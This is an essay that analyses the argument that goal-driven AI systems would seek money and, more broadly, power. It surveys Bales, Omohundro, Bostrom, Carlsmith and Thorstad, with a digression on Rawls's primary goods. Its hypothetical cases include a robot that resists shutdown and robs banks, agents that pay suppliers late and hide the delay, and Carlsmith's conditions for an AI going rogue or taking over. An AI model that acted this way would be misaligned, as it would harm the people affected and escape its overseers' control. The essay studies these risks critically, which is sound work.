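# From seeking money to seeking power: would AI systems generally seek substantial power?

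## The argument from money to power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims would pursue some of the same means, such as money, computing power and protection from interference. Some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it to argue that future AI systems might generally seek a lot of power, even if nobody builds them to want it. Money is a natural starting point because almost everyone grants that it is useful for almost everything. The argument is about what AI systems would try to get. Whether they would succeed depends on other things, such as how capable they are and what people do to stop them.

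### Goals, means and expected utility

Suppose a woman wants to be at her sister's wedding in another city. She wants this for its own sake, so it is a final goal. She also wants a train ticket and the ninety dollars it costs, but only because they will get her to the wedding, so they are instrumental goals. If her sister called off the wedding, the woman would no longer need the ticket, but she could still use the ninety dollars for her other goals.

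She cannot be certain of arriving on time. Decision theorists handle this kind of uncertainty by calculating expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value to the agent multiplied by its probability. Suppose arriving for the ceremony is worth 100 to her and arriving only for the dinner is worth 40. The train gets her to the ceremony nine times in ten and otherwise only to the dinner, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. A thirty-dollar bus gets her to the ceremony six times in ten and otherwise only to the dinner, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. If she has only thirty dollars, she has to take the bus. Another sixty would raise the best expected utility she can get from 76 to 94, and that gain of 18 measures how useful the extra money is to her.

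The calculation doesn't depend on what the agent values at 100, so it would apply equally to an agent that cared only about counting grains of sand. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that assuming an agent maximizes expected utility places a substantial constraint on how it chooses means, but none on the content of its final goals.

An AI system is goal-driven if it selects actions because they promote some goal. For example, a purchasing program is goal-driven if it predicts how ordering from each supplier would affect a warehouse's costs and places the order that lowers them most, whether or not it has any experiences. A spam filter that sorts mail by its resemblance to earlier spam does not select actions this way.

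### The argument in five steps

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, packs the argument into a single paragraph. Spread out, it runs as follows:

1. Some AI systems will be goal-driven.
2. Money helps with most goals.
3. Agents tend to pursue what helps with their goals, so many goal-driven systems will try to acquire money.
4. More money usually helps more, so the pursuit does not stop early, and a system might seek enormous wealth.
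5. The same holds for other forms of power.

So AI systems might generally seek substantial power.

Bales hedges throughout, writing that money is "plausibly" helpful, that more of it is "typically" useful, and that systems "might" go on to seek great wealth. Small doubts add up over five steps. If each step had a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three. Even if a step failed, AI systems could still come to seek power by some other route.

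Bales borrows a definition of power from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. On this definition, power is roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. It includes money and technologies with many uses, such as computing and energy generation. This is power in the sense of a capacity to bring things about (power-to), as distinct from a capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do (power-over). It is then close to a tautology that power is useful, because something that helped with only a few goals would not count as power. But the definition does not determine which things count as power, how much of them is worth having, or whether a given system will seek them. The example of money therefore matters, because people can check whether money is useful for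 particular goals.

The premise that some systems will be goal-driven has become the easiest of the five to grant. Bales describes two ways this could happen. Developers might build such systems deliberately, because it is useful to be able to give an AI system a goal, or goal pursuit might emerge in training without anyone intending it. Tarsney describes one deliberate design, the language agent, in which a person states an objective in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and revises it in response to feedback. Agents of this general kind are now common products. Emergence is more speculative. According to Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pursuing goals is a good way to get through complicated tasks, so training a system on such tasks may produce goal pursuit as a by-product. Carlsmith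 also lists several reasons to expect systems that plan towards objectives, and puts the most weight on their usefulness.

Eric Drexler, whose view Bales and colleagues report, holds that building advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. He may well be right, and that would matter a good deal for policy, but other people could still build systems that do have goals. A more philosophical objection, which Bales credits to a referee, draws on John Haugeland's idea that nothing can be goal-driven unless it "gives a damn", and adds that giving a damn requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks this objection should shift opinion somewhat but doesn't settle the matter, since future systems might come to give a damn, and since pursuing goals in a weaker sense may be enough for the worry. The second reply seems stronger, because a trading program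 that reliably picks whichever action brings in the most money will compete for money whether or not it cares about anything.

Near the start of a paper about what would happen to humanity if AI systems acquired great power, Bales sketches the argument to explain why some people take that possibility seriously. Bales admits that the sketch "hardly makes an undeniable case" and calls even the longer treatments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Carlsmith "very far from decisive". In a footnote, Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because of doubts about some aspects of the argument and partly because people will probably act to reduce the risk. Only the doubts count against the argument itself, because someone who relied entirely on the precautions could still accept every step as an account of what would happen without them.

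### Where the idea comes from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its first extended treatment. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The accompanying lecture, transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, uses a chess-playing robot as its running example. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it would resist being switched off. More space, time, energy and matter would also help it, as they would help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explicitly adds money to the argument. In this version, the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Money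 would buy chess books and hire tutors, so the robot develops a subgoal of acquiring it, and Omohundro extends the reasoning to robbing banks. The robot's goal has no ceiling, since there is always another game to win, and it is unclear how much the result depends on that.

Omohundro also offered a reason to expect advanced systems to maximize expected utility. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without improving its position by its own standards, and others can exploit it. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove such flaws, and that a system without them behaves as an expected utility maximizer. Tarsney adopts expected utility as a working assumption but is sceptical of arguments of this type.

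Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. Paraphrased, the thesis is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve almost any final goal in many circumstances, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom sorted these things into five categories: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file tax returns, for example, which serves many of their ends by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to file them.

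Bostrom's main addition was to show why the instrumental convergence thesis is needed. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, an observer can infer little about a system's final goals from the fact that it is very intelligent. Instrumental convergence restores some predictability, because the observer can infer what the system would find useful without knowing those goals. Bostrom noted that an agent may not find it worthwhile to accumulate more resources if it has no easy way to gather them, or if its rivals have already taken them. Even when an agent does have reason to seek resources, an observer can't infer which particular plan it would choose. Later critics have pressed harder on the step from a thing's being useful to an agent's pursuing it. *Instrumental convergence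 and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) treats these as separate claims.

Tarsney notes that neither Omohundro's 2008 work nor Bostrom's 2012 paper makes much explicit use of the concept of power. Later work made it central, and Carlsmith's report is among the most influential examples. Carlsmith groups Bostrom's categories under the heading of power and uses them in a six-premise argument about systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. He also tries to avoid relying on the model of a utility maximizer. He describes power as useful "almost by definition" but treats the claim that AI systems would seek it as empirical. For example, one can imagine a system running an electrical grid that wrongly aims to supply only one of two towns, plans cleverly to that end, and never considers plans that involve gaining power. Carlsmith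 suspects that such a system would be hard to produce, though perhaps training could do it.

Carlsmith also made the thesis depend more openly on circumstances. Most people do not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The same person can look unambitious or grasping depending on how hard the money is to get. This suggests that modest behaviour in an AI system with few opportunities would be weak evidence about what it would do with many.

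### What "generally" and "substantial" could mean

Two words in Bales's conclusion can be read in more than one way. One is "generally", which can refer to possible goals or to actual AI systems. Tarsney reads it as the claim that agents with most possible final goals would tend by default to seek power, provided they were rational about means. On that reading, someone who knew nothing about an agent's goals could still expect it to seek power. But Bales and colleagues observe that what ultimately matters is the goals future systems will actually have, which may not be typical of possible goals. Developers' intentions, technical limits and training material will all narrow the range. What is actual can differ greatly from what is typical of the possible. For example, most books are readable even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish, because people choose which letters to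 write.

Tarsney connects results about possible goals to real systems through the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of knowing, before release, whether training has given a system the goals its developers intended. If most possible goals favour power, and neither intelligence nor training reliably excludes such goals, then nobody should be extremely confident that a new and very capable system will not seek power. This is much weaker than a forecast that most systems will. Most real systems could also seek power even if most possible goals did not call for it, since, as Bales and colleagues mention, people might give AI systems power-seeking goals on purpose. For example, a trading system that a bank instructs to make as much money as it can would seek money even without instrumental convergence.

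"Substantial" power could mean more power than the task needs or, at the extreme, enough to disempower humanity. If someone asks an AI system to book a flight, and it opens a line of credit and keeps it for later use, it has sought more power than the task needs without threatening civilization. There is a lot of room between the two senses. One of Carlsmith's premises is that some systems will seek power in unintended ways with high impact, for which Carlsmith suggests a threshold of a trillion dollars of total damage. The permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity requires a further premise. The "huge levels of wealth" that Bales mentions would far exceed the needs of most tasks, but a system could seek them and still fall well short of seeking control over everyone. Similarly, most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank and very few want to rule the world. Thorstad makes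 the general point that the claim that agents would pursue power implies nothing about how much of it they would pursue.

Someone could therefore accept that most possible goals favour having more power than a task needs, and still deny that most of the systems people build will seek enough to disempower humanity. The discussion below first covers how money is useful to an AI system, then the theorems, which mostly concern possible goals, and finally the experiments and incidents, which concern systems that people have actually built.

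## Why money would help an AI system with most goals

The second step of the argument, that money helps with most goals, rests on some ordinary properties of money. People can exchange it for almost anything for sale. Without it, a timber owner who needs a lawyer would have to find one who wants timber. Money also divides easily, unlike a truck, so its owner can spend only as much as a purchase requires. It keeps most of its value from one year to the next, despite inflation, and its owner can send it to another continent at little cost.

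An AI system can also hold money without deciding what to spend it on. Suppose a system has $1,000 and will need either extra computing time or the use of a truck next month, with equal probability. Each costs $1,000, and having the right one gives the system a utility of 10. If it buys computing time today, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it waits until it knows which it needs, it gets the full 10. Waiting has no advantage if the system already knows it will need computing time.

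### Three systems with a million dollars

Three hypothetical AI systems with unrelated goals each gain the use of a million dollars. The first tries to prove as many theorems as it can. It could rent more processors to try thousands of approaches at once, or pay specialists to point out the promising ones. No amount of money would get it a proof of a false statement, but money could remove much of what slows it down.

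Another system tries to protect a particular forest. With money, it could buy the surrounding land, hire rangers, order satellite images, and buy logging rights from a timber company to keep them unused. Drought could still damage the forest, and a government could still build a road through it, but the forest would be a good deal safer.

The last system has one minute to answer a single question, such as how high a mountain is. It probably has the answer already. It might spend a few cents on a better survey database, but the rest of the million would be no use to it, because a new survey would take longer than a minute.

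The theorem prover and the forest protector would buy almost entirely different things, so they share only the early stage of getting the money. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website explaining mathematics and AI safety, makes a similar point about making diamonds and making paperclips. The products have almost nothing in common, but an efficient way of transporting energy would help with both.

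Money can be useful to a system even if its goal is trivial. In another of the Arbital examples, a system tries to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. It would have reason to build a fortress around the button and store energy for repairs, which could cost a fortune. This goal is more trivial than the last system's goal of answering a question about a mountain, but money is more useful for it because keeping a button pressed has no deadline.

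### Rawls's primary goods

The idea that some things are useful whatever one wants has a well-known precedent in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls looked for principles of justice that people with very different aims could accept. He imagined people choosing the principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these people know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own characteristics or what they want out of life. They therefore have to ask for things that would be useful whatever their aims turn out to be.

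Rawls counted income and wealth among the primary goods, which "a rational man wants whatever else he wants". He also listed rights, liberties, opportunities and a sense of one's own worth. He assumed that people would prefer more of these goods to less because having more generally makes them more successful in advancing their ends.

Someone predicting the behaviour of an AI system with unknown goals is in much the same position as the people behind the veil, but the system itself usually knows its goals. If it wants to protect one forest, it gains nothing from money's usefulness for proving theorems. The flexibility of money is valuable to it only to the extent that it is unsure what the forest will need.

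Two philosophers objected in 1973 that primary goods are not neutral between ways of life. Adrian Piper summarizes both objections in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Adina Schwartz argued that if the people behind the veil of ignorance prefer more primary goods to fewer, they will help create a society based on a preference for more wealth, which anyone who turned out to be a socialist would find unacceptable. Thomas Nagel argued that the concept of primary goods favours individualistic lives over those that depend on how people are related to one another. He wrote that primary goods "are not equally valuable in pursuit of all conceptions of the good" (quoted in Lehning 1990, *Liberalism and Capabilities*).

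Schwartz wrote about whole societies, but her example suggests that extra wealth could also set back a single agent by its own standards. An AI system might aim to hold no assets, for instance, or to keep a village free of commerce. Such goals are easy to invent, though few people would have a reason to give them to a system. Nagel's point probably applies to more systems, because money could help with nearly every goal and still help much more with some than with others. A system that wanted two estranged brothers to make peace of their own accord could buy them train tickets to the same town, but bribing them to reconcile would defeat the purpose.

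Rawls responded largely by narrowing the claim. In the preface to the revised edition, he calls the original account of primary goods a serious weakness of the book, because it left unclear whether these goods depend only on facts of human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. The revised account relies on the ideal and defines primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life. In his essay "Social Unity and Primary Goods", published in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he still describes income and wealth as all-purpose means with an exchange value. But he denies that surveying the ends people actually have could identify the primary goods, since people may share few ends or none. He adds that a just society need not help people with every end, because some people want to oppress others.

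Rawls later treated the charge of bias towards individualism as a misunderstanding, in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (Rawls, 1988). According to Lehning, Rawls wanted the state to give citizens an equal opportunity to advance any conception of the good that respects the principles of justice.

This may be a good reply about justice, but it removes most of the support Rawls could have given the argument about AI. An AI system is not a citizen, and its goal need not be one that a just society would permit. Only the older version, on which primary goods are useful for whatever one wants, carries over to AI. Rawls came to think that version inadequate for a theory of justice. It could still be true of money, depending on what money can do for a given agent.

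Another passage of Rawls's essay in Sen and Williams suggests that some systems would need money more than people do. Rawls imagines one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. The same income will not satisfy them equally, but he replies that citizens can revise their ends and can fairly be held responsible for fitting their tastes to the income they can expect. A system with a fixed final goal could not revise it. If that goal were expensive to achieve, the system would still have a use for money long after a person in its place had learned to want something cheaper.

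Amartya Sen, the economist who co-edited that collection, raised a different difficulty. According to Lehning, Sen argued that people vary in what they can do with the same goods. A disabled person may need a larger income than other people to move about freely, and differences in health, climate and body size have similar effects. Sen concluded that one can't judge how well off people are from their goods alone. The same applies to judging how much money would help an AI system, which may be able to do much less or much more with it than a person could.

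### Owning money and controlling it

Rawls called income and wealth *social* goods because a society's major institutions regulate how people get them. At present those institutions mostly leave out AI systems. The law does not generally treat an AI system as a person, so a system can't own a bank balance, sign a lease in its own name or sue a supplier for failing to deliver. When a trading program makes a profit, the money belongs to the firm or person it trades for. A company's directors can let software decide how to spend the company's money, but the company still owns it.

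For this argument, whether an AI system can spend money matters more than whether it can own it. A thousand dollars will rent the same processors whether the system owns the money or only controls it. Consumer agents now make purchases through accounts that their users connect, and a business can give an agent a budget for cloud computing or advertising. In some experiments, agents have had budgets for running small businesses. In all these arrangements, a person can lower the limit or close the account, so the system can use the money only as long as somebody allows it.

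Digital wallets for cryptocurrency can give a system firmer control. Anyone who has a wallet's private key, a very long secret number, can authorize payments from it. The network checks that each payment has a valid signature, regardless of whether a person or a program produced it. If a system had the only copy of the key, nobody else could spend the money, even if a court decided that someone else owned it. Sole control is harder to arrange than it sounds, because a developer may keep a copy of the key or be able to read it from the computer on which the system runs. Exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money also often involves an identity check.

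Sen's point about turning goods into abilities applies here, because money would be less useful to an AI system than to a person in some ways and more useful in others. With $10,000, a person can rent a flat or see a doctor. An AI system needs neither, and if it wanted to rent a warehouse, it would probably need a person to sign the contract and collect the keys. But it could also buy things that no person can. An agent that runs on a commercial language model can pay for more of that model's time and set several copies to work on a problem at once, while a mathematician who is stuck can't buy a second brain.

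However, a system can get much of what it needs without spending money. Its developer or user normally supplies the processors, electricity and software tools. The web offers a lot of free information and software, and people will often answer questions for free. By the measure used for the wedding journey, extra money is worth almost nothing to a theorem-proving system whose developer already gives it all the processors it can use, however much those processors cost the developer. A system might also get what it wants unlawfully, for example by breaking into a data centre's computers instead of renting them.

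Money isn't on Omohundro's original list of useful resources, and a system can use it to get matter or energy only if somebody is willing to sell them. According to Arbital, a narrowly described strategy is more likely than a general one to have a better alternative. For example, it is hard to think of a better plan than "acquire resources", but there are obviously better ways to do that than mining with pickaxes. Money is much more widely useful than a pickaxe, but earning it is still only one way to get resources, and for many systems asking the user is quicker.

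### Which systems money would help

Whether money helps with "most" goals depends partly on how one counts them. Arbital describes a rough test for strategies in general. It considers all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language and keeps those that could work as utility functions. A strategy counts as convergent if it seems to serve at least 90 per cent of them. The article acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary, and the test relies on intuition about the programs rather than checking each one. Few of these goals would have a one-minute deadline or a ban on paying for things, so acquiring resources probably does well on this test. Money does less well, because many of the goals might concern things that nobody sells.

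Money would help less often with the tasks that people give to AI systems. A great many of these tasks resemble the question about the mountain. When someone asks for a translation or a summary, the system already has everything it needs and finishes within seconds, so money would add little or nothing. People can also write restrictions into a goal. If a user wants a proof found without paid help, paying for help would not achieve what the user asked for.

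Money would help an AI system most when its goal takes months to pursue, uses up things that other people sell, and requires more than its operators provide, provided the system has some way to pay. An agent that manages a warehouse or carries out a long research project could easily fit this description, and the forest protector would. The second step is hard to deny for such systems, and it matters little that they can't own anything while someone lets them spend. The step is false or nearly so for a system that has a short task and everything it needs to complete it. Bales's cautious wording is therefore easier to defend than the claim that money helps with almost any goal an AI system might have. That could change as developers give agents longer tasks and more ways to pay for things.

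## When a useful means is actually pursued

Money would help many AI systems with their goals, but it does not follow that those systems would try to get it. To reach that conclusion, the argument relies on the premises that some AI systems will be goal-driven and that agents tend to pursue what helps with their goals.

### From usefulness to pursuit

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis moves from usefulness to pursuit in a single sentence. Thorstad separates it into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Facts about what money can buy support only Goal Realization. Several later statements of the thesis, including one by Bales and colleagues, mention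 only usefulness, so two people can accept "instrumental convergence" and still expect quite different behaviour from AI systems.

Thorstad illustrates the difference with his own case. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes compromises these values, but he would not abandon them for a large gain. Goal Realization concerns individual goals, whereas an agent usually has several and has to act on all of them together.

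An AI system might differ from Thorstad. It might have only one goal, or its other goals might give no weight to bank depositors. That is a fair reply, but it means the usefulness of money is no longer enough to support the conclusion. The argument must also show that AI systems will lack the values that stop most people from robbing banks.

Thorstad's last claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. Predicting a catastrophe requires this claim, but a weaker one is enough to conclude that AI systems might seek substantial power.

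The philosopher Dmitri Gallow similarly separates the claim that a means is useful from the claim that a system will pursue it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, which follows Gallow's analysis, argues that the strength of both claims depends on which goals very intelligent systems are likely to have and on how rational those systems are.

### What can come between

Suppose an AI agent runs a warehouse and has the goal of keeping its costs down. An extra $50,000 would let it buy stock in bulk, and it could raise the money by paying the company's suppliers two months late. It might still pay them on time, for any of several reasons:

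- It has a competing goal, such as keeping the suppliers willing to deliver.
- It follows a rule against late payment, whatever the savings.
- The cost is too high, because juggling the invoices would use up more computing time than the bulk discount is worth.
- The risk is too high, because a supplier might complain and the manager might then replace the agent.
- There is a better route to the same end, such as asking the manager for $50,000.

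The money would be equally useful in all five cases, but making the agent more capable would affect the obstacles differently. Cost and risk would shrink, because the agent could juggle invoices more cheaply and hide the delay better. Greater capability alone would not weaken a competing goal or a rule, although a clever agent may find a way to follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Better routes could multiply, since a more capable agent also has more ways to save money honestly.

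In a February 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith complains that people often leave such matters vague when they appeal to instrumental convergence, as did some of his own earlier work. The essay lists conditions under which an AI system would "go rogue", by which he means seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. The conditions fall into three groups.

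The conditions on agency require a system to search through plans, judge them by some criteria, and act on the basis of this process. The ability to plan is not enough, since a language model writing a heist novel may produce an excellent plan for a robbery without acting on any plan of its own. The system also has to stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers have to include going rogue.

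Training might remove such plans from the search. Carlsmith's 2021 report discusses the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison with people, who rarely consider murdering someone who is in their way, perhaps because they were raised so thoroughly not to. Carlsmith replies that murder seldom serves people's aims anyway, and that he would expect people to consider it much more often in violent and lawless places where it did. This fits his suspicion that a system like the electrical grid planner, which never considers gaining power, would be hard to produce.

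The system's motives must meet two conditions. It must care at least a little about what happens in the world as a result of its actions, and it must care about a long enough period of time. A short deadline leaves little time to gain power and use it, and Carlsmith expects that many of the tasks people want done are too short for large-scale power-seeking to be useful. Others are longer, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. He sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about an unlimited future, but such a system could arise by accident, for example if a system trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm centuries from now.

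### When going rogue would pay

The remaining conditions concern incentives. A system compares its best rogue option with its best alternative, and Carlsmith names four factors in this comparison besides the chance of success. *Satisfaction* is how good the alternative is by the system's own standards. *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would gain. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, and *failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

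His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under another name. Carlsmith attaches no numbers to her feelings, but invented ones show how the parts combine. Let *p* be her chance of success, and suppose her satisfaction with her present job is 50, her ambition 120, her inhibition about lying and stealing 40, and her failure aversion 100. The expected utility of the theft is then

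*p* × (120 − 40) − (1 − *p*) × 100.

At even odds this comes to 40 − 50 = −10, below the 50 she gets from her job, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above five in six. If she disliked lying and stealing twice as much, a successful theft would be worth only 120 − 80 = 40 to her, so she would keep her job even if success were certain.

Societies protect themselves from crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith expects people will need to combine the two approaches for AI systems as well. He calls changing what a system can do "option control" and changing what it wants "motivation control."

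The case for expecting power-seeking is strongest where option control has failed. Carlsmith points out that much of the classic literature imagines a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Its chance of success would be close to one, so failure aversion would hardly matter. If it disliked lying, it could look for a way to take over without lying, so inhibition might not matter much either. The choice would then depend on whether the system saw some benefit in having taken over, relative to its best alternative. Even a weak version of instrumental convergence might be enough to give it that benefit.

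Some scruples, however, would apply to every path. A system that minded people losing control of their future would object to the result of any takeover. In Carlsmith's terms, its ambition would be low or negative. So a system's attitude to the outcome seems more important than its scruples about the means, at least if it is powerful enough to choose among many routes.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have such an advantage if AI progress were extremely fast. But he expects other AI systems to exist by then, including earlier ones that people use to guard against it. He thinks companies are already on course to build systems that meet the conditions on agency and motives, or come close, but that it is much less clear whether the incentives will favour going rogue.

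Most ways of seeking power are less dramatic than going rogue. If the warehouse agent asks its manager for a larger budget, it breaks no rule and loses almost nothing if the manager refuses. By the same comparison, asking is worthwhile even if the money would help only slightly. Goal Pursuit is therefore much easier to accept for power that people would willingly hand over than for power an agent would have to take.

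### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument fails before the question of how to weigh incentives arises. Almost all philosophers accept that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, a person who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Sharadin takes Bostrom to argue that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources would promote almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire them. Whether this is true depends on what "promote" means. Sharadin considers one account based on probability and another based on "fit", and concludes that neither supports the argument.

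The probabilistic account could cause trouble because whether an action promotes a goal depends on what the action is compared with. Suppose the warehouse agent has a 50 per cent chance of meeting its cost target if it does nothing, 70 per cent if it pays suppliers late, and 80 per cent if it asks the manager for money. Paying late promotes the goal compared with doing nothing but sets it back compared with asking. Something can therefore be useful in the ordinary sense and still be a worse choice than what the agent would otherwise have done.

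This is a good objection to the careless step from "resources are useful" to "the agent has a reason to take them", but it seems less damaging to a forecast of behaviour. An agent that ranks its plans by their chance of success will carry out the one it ranks highest, whether or not philosophers would say that the plan promotes its goal. The forecaster still has to show that a plan to acquire extreme amounts of resources would rank highest.

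Sharadin also notes that philosophers have usually drawn optimistic conclusions from this pattern of reasoning. On a common reading of Kant, for instance, people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another. Bostrom allowed that cooperating with people could be an AI system's best way to reach its goal, but he worried that the system would cooperate only as long as that remained true. A system whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would turn against people once it expected that doing so would let it calculate more digits.

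### Whether the system must maximize expected utility

Thorstad mentions a doubt about the goal-driven systems themselves, for which he cites Bales. Many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that an AI system is well described as having goals and optimizing them, often in the sense of maximizing expected utility, and this may not be obvious. Omohundro's agent that drives in circles between three cities belongs to the best-known argument for the assumption. In its full form, the argument relies on a theorem that an agent acts as though it were maximizing expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

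- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks B between A and C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble.

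Another part of the argument is that if an agent broke any of these conditions, others could exploit it by offering a series of trades sure to leave it worse off, and that highly capable systems would not be exploitable.

Philosophers have found trades of this kind for the other three conditions but not for continuity. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten risk of some disaster and the same amount to avoid a one-in-ten-billion risk. This doesn't guarantee a loss, though it may be strange.

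Capable agents may also have little reason to remove every inconsistency. Three company directors might rank sites for a new office as follows: Leeds, Bristol, Cardiff; Bristol, Cardiff, Leeds; and Cardiff, Leeds, Bristol. By majority vote, the board prefers Leeds to Bristol, Bristol to Cardiff, and Cardiff to Leeds. Many companies with boards that vote like this survive fierce competition, presumably because outsiders can seldom exploit the inconsistency. Consistency takes computation, and an AI system might do better to use that computation to spot fraud, a more common way to lose money.

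A more basic difficulty is that any behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. These trades could be rational, though they look irrational, if the agent values a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. An observer who knows that a system maximizes expected utility therefore can't predict what it will do without also knowing something about what it values.

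The argument from money can work without this assumption. A chess program can take an undefended queen without having consistent preferences about everything, and an AI agent could likewise recognize that a larger budget is useful. The argument in Carlsmith's 2021 report requires only that systems do something close enough to planning for people to predict their behavior on that basis. But he names this as one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead, because someone might show that systems plan in a loose sense and then make predictions that require planning in a strict sense. A system that plans only loosely will miss some useful means and abandon others halfway. For such a system, Step 3 describes a tendency, which its training could strengthen or weaken.

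### Power without a wish to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun raised a different objection in 2019. As Carlsmith reports it, people may seek power because evolution often selected for it directly, and AI systems will not share that history. The wish to dominate would then be something evolution added to human intelligence, and an intelligent machine could lack it. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related point, joking that women are a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect.

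Carlsmith replies that the argument is based on the usefulness of power, not on an inference from people to machines. Power is useful for pursuing objectives, he argues, so a system that plans towards an objective has an incentive to get power, whatever it feels about power itself. A water engineer who gets a court order to flood forty farms for a reservoir exercises considerable power over the farmers, but may take no pleasure in it.

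One of Carlsmith's examples suggests that machines can learn such behaviour without an intrinsic preference for it. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team any direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the way into their room. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. As the argument predicts, the hiders took control of the ramp only once it became useful to their opponents. However, Carlsmith is unsure how much planning the players did, and they learned over a great many games in which nobody discouraged them from taking objects.

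The remaining, stronger version of the objection is that developers can deliberately try to build AI systems that don't seek power, whereas evolution was not directed at producing creatures like that. Carlsmith accepts that building such systems might not be very hard. Power would then be useful to AI systems that had no inclination to seek it, much as the money in a bank would be useful to Thorstad, who has no inclination to take it.

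### The argument from misalignment

Several writers, including Carlsmith, give reasons to doubt that training will go so well. Thorstad calls their reasoning the argument from misalignment and sets it out as two premises from which Catastrophic Goal Pursuit follows. The first is that people will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents, roughly, agents whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. The second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

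Each premise is plausible on some reading of "misaligned", but the premises must all be true on the same reading. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, and it would not be surprising if developers built many systems with flaws that small. The second premise is plausible only for much worse misalignment, and Thorstad offers two possibilities. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent assigns far less disvalue to human disempowerment than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the disvalue of disempowerment.

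Suppose that human disempowerment ought to count as a loss of 1,000,000 and that a theorem-proving system gains 1 from each proof. In a case of catastrophic underweighting, training might leave the system counting disempowerment as a loss of only 10, so that eleven extra proofs would outweigh it. If the system counted the loss correctly but could prove two million extra theorems by seizing the world's computers, the theorems would still outweigh the loss. This second case could not happen if the value of further theorems levelled off early enough.

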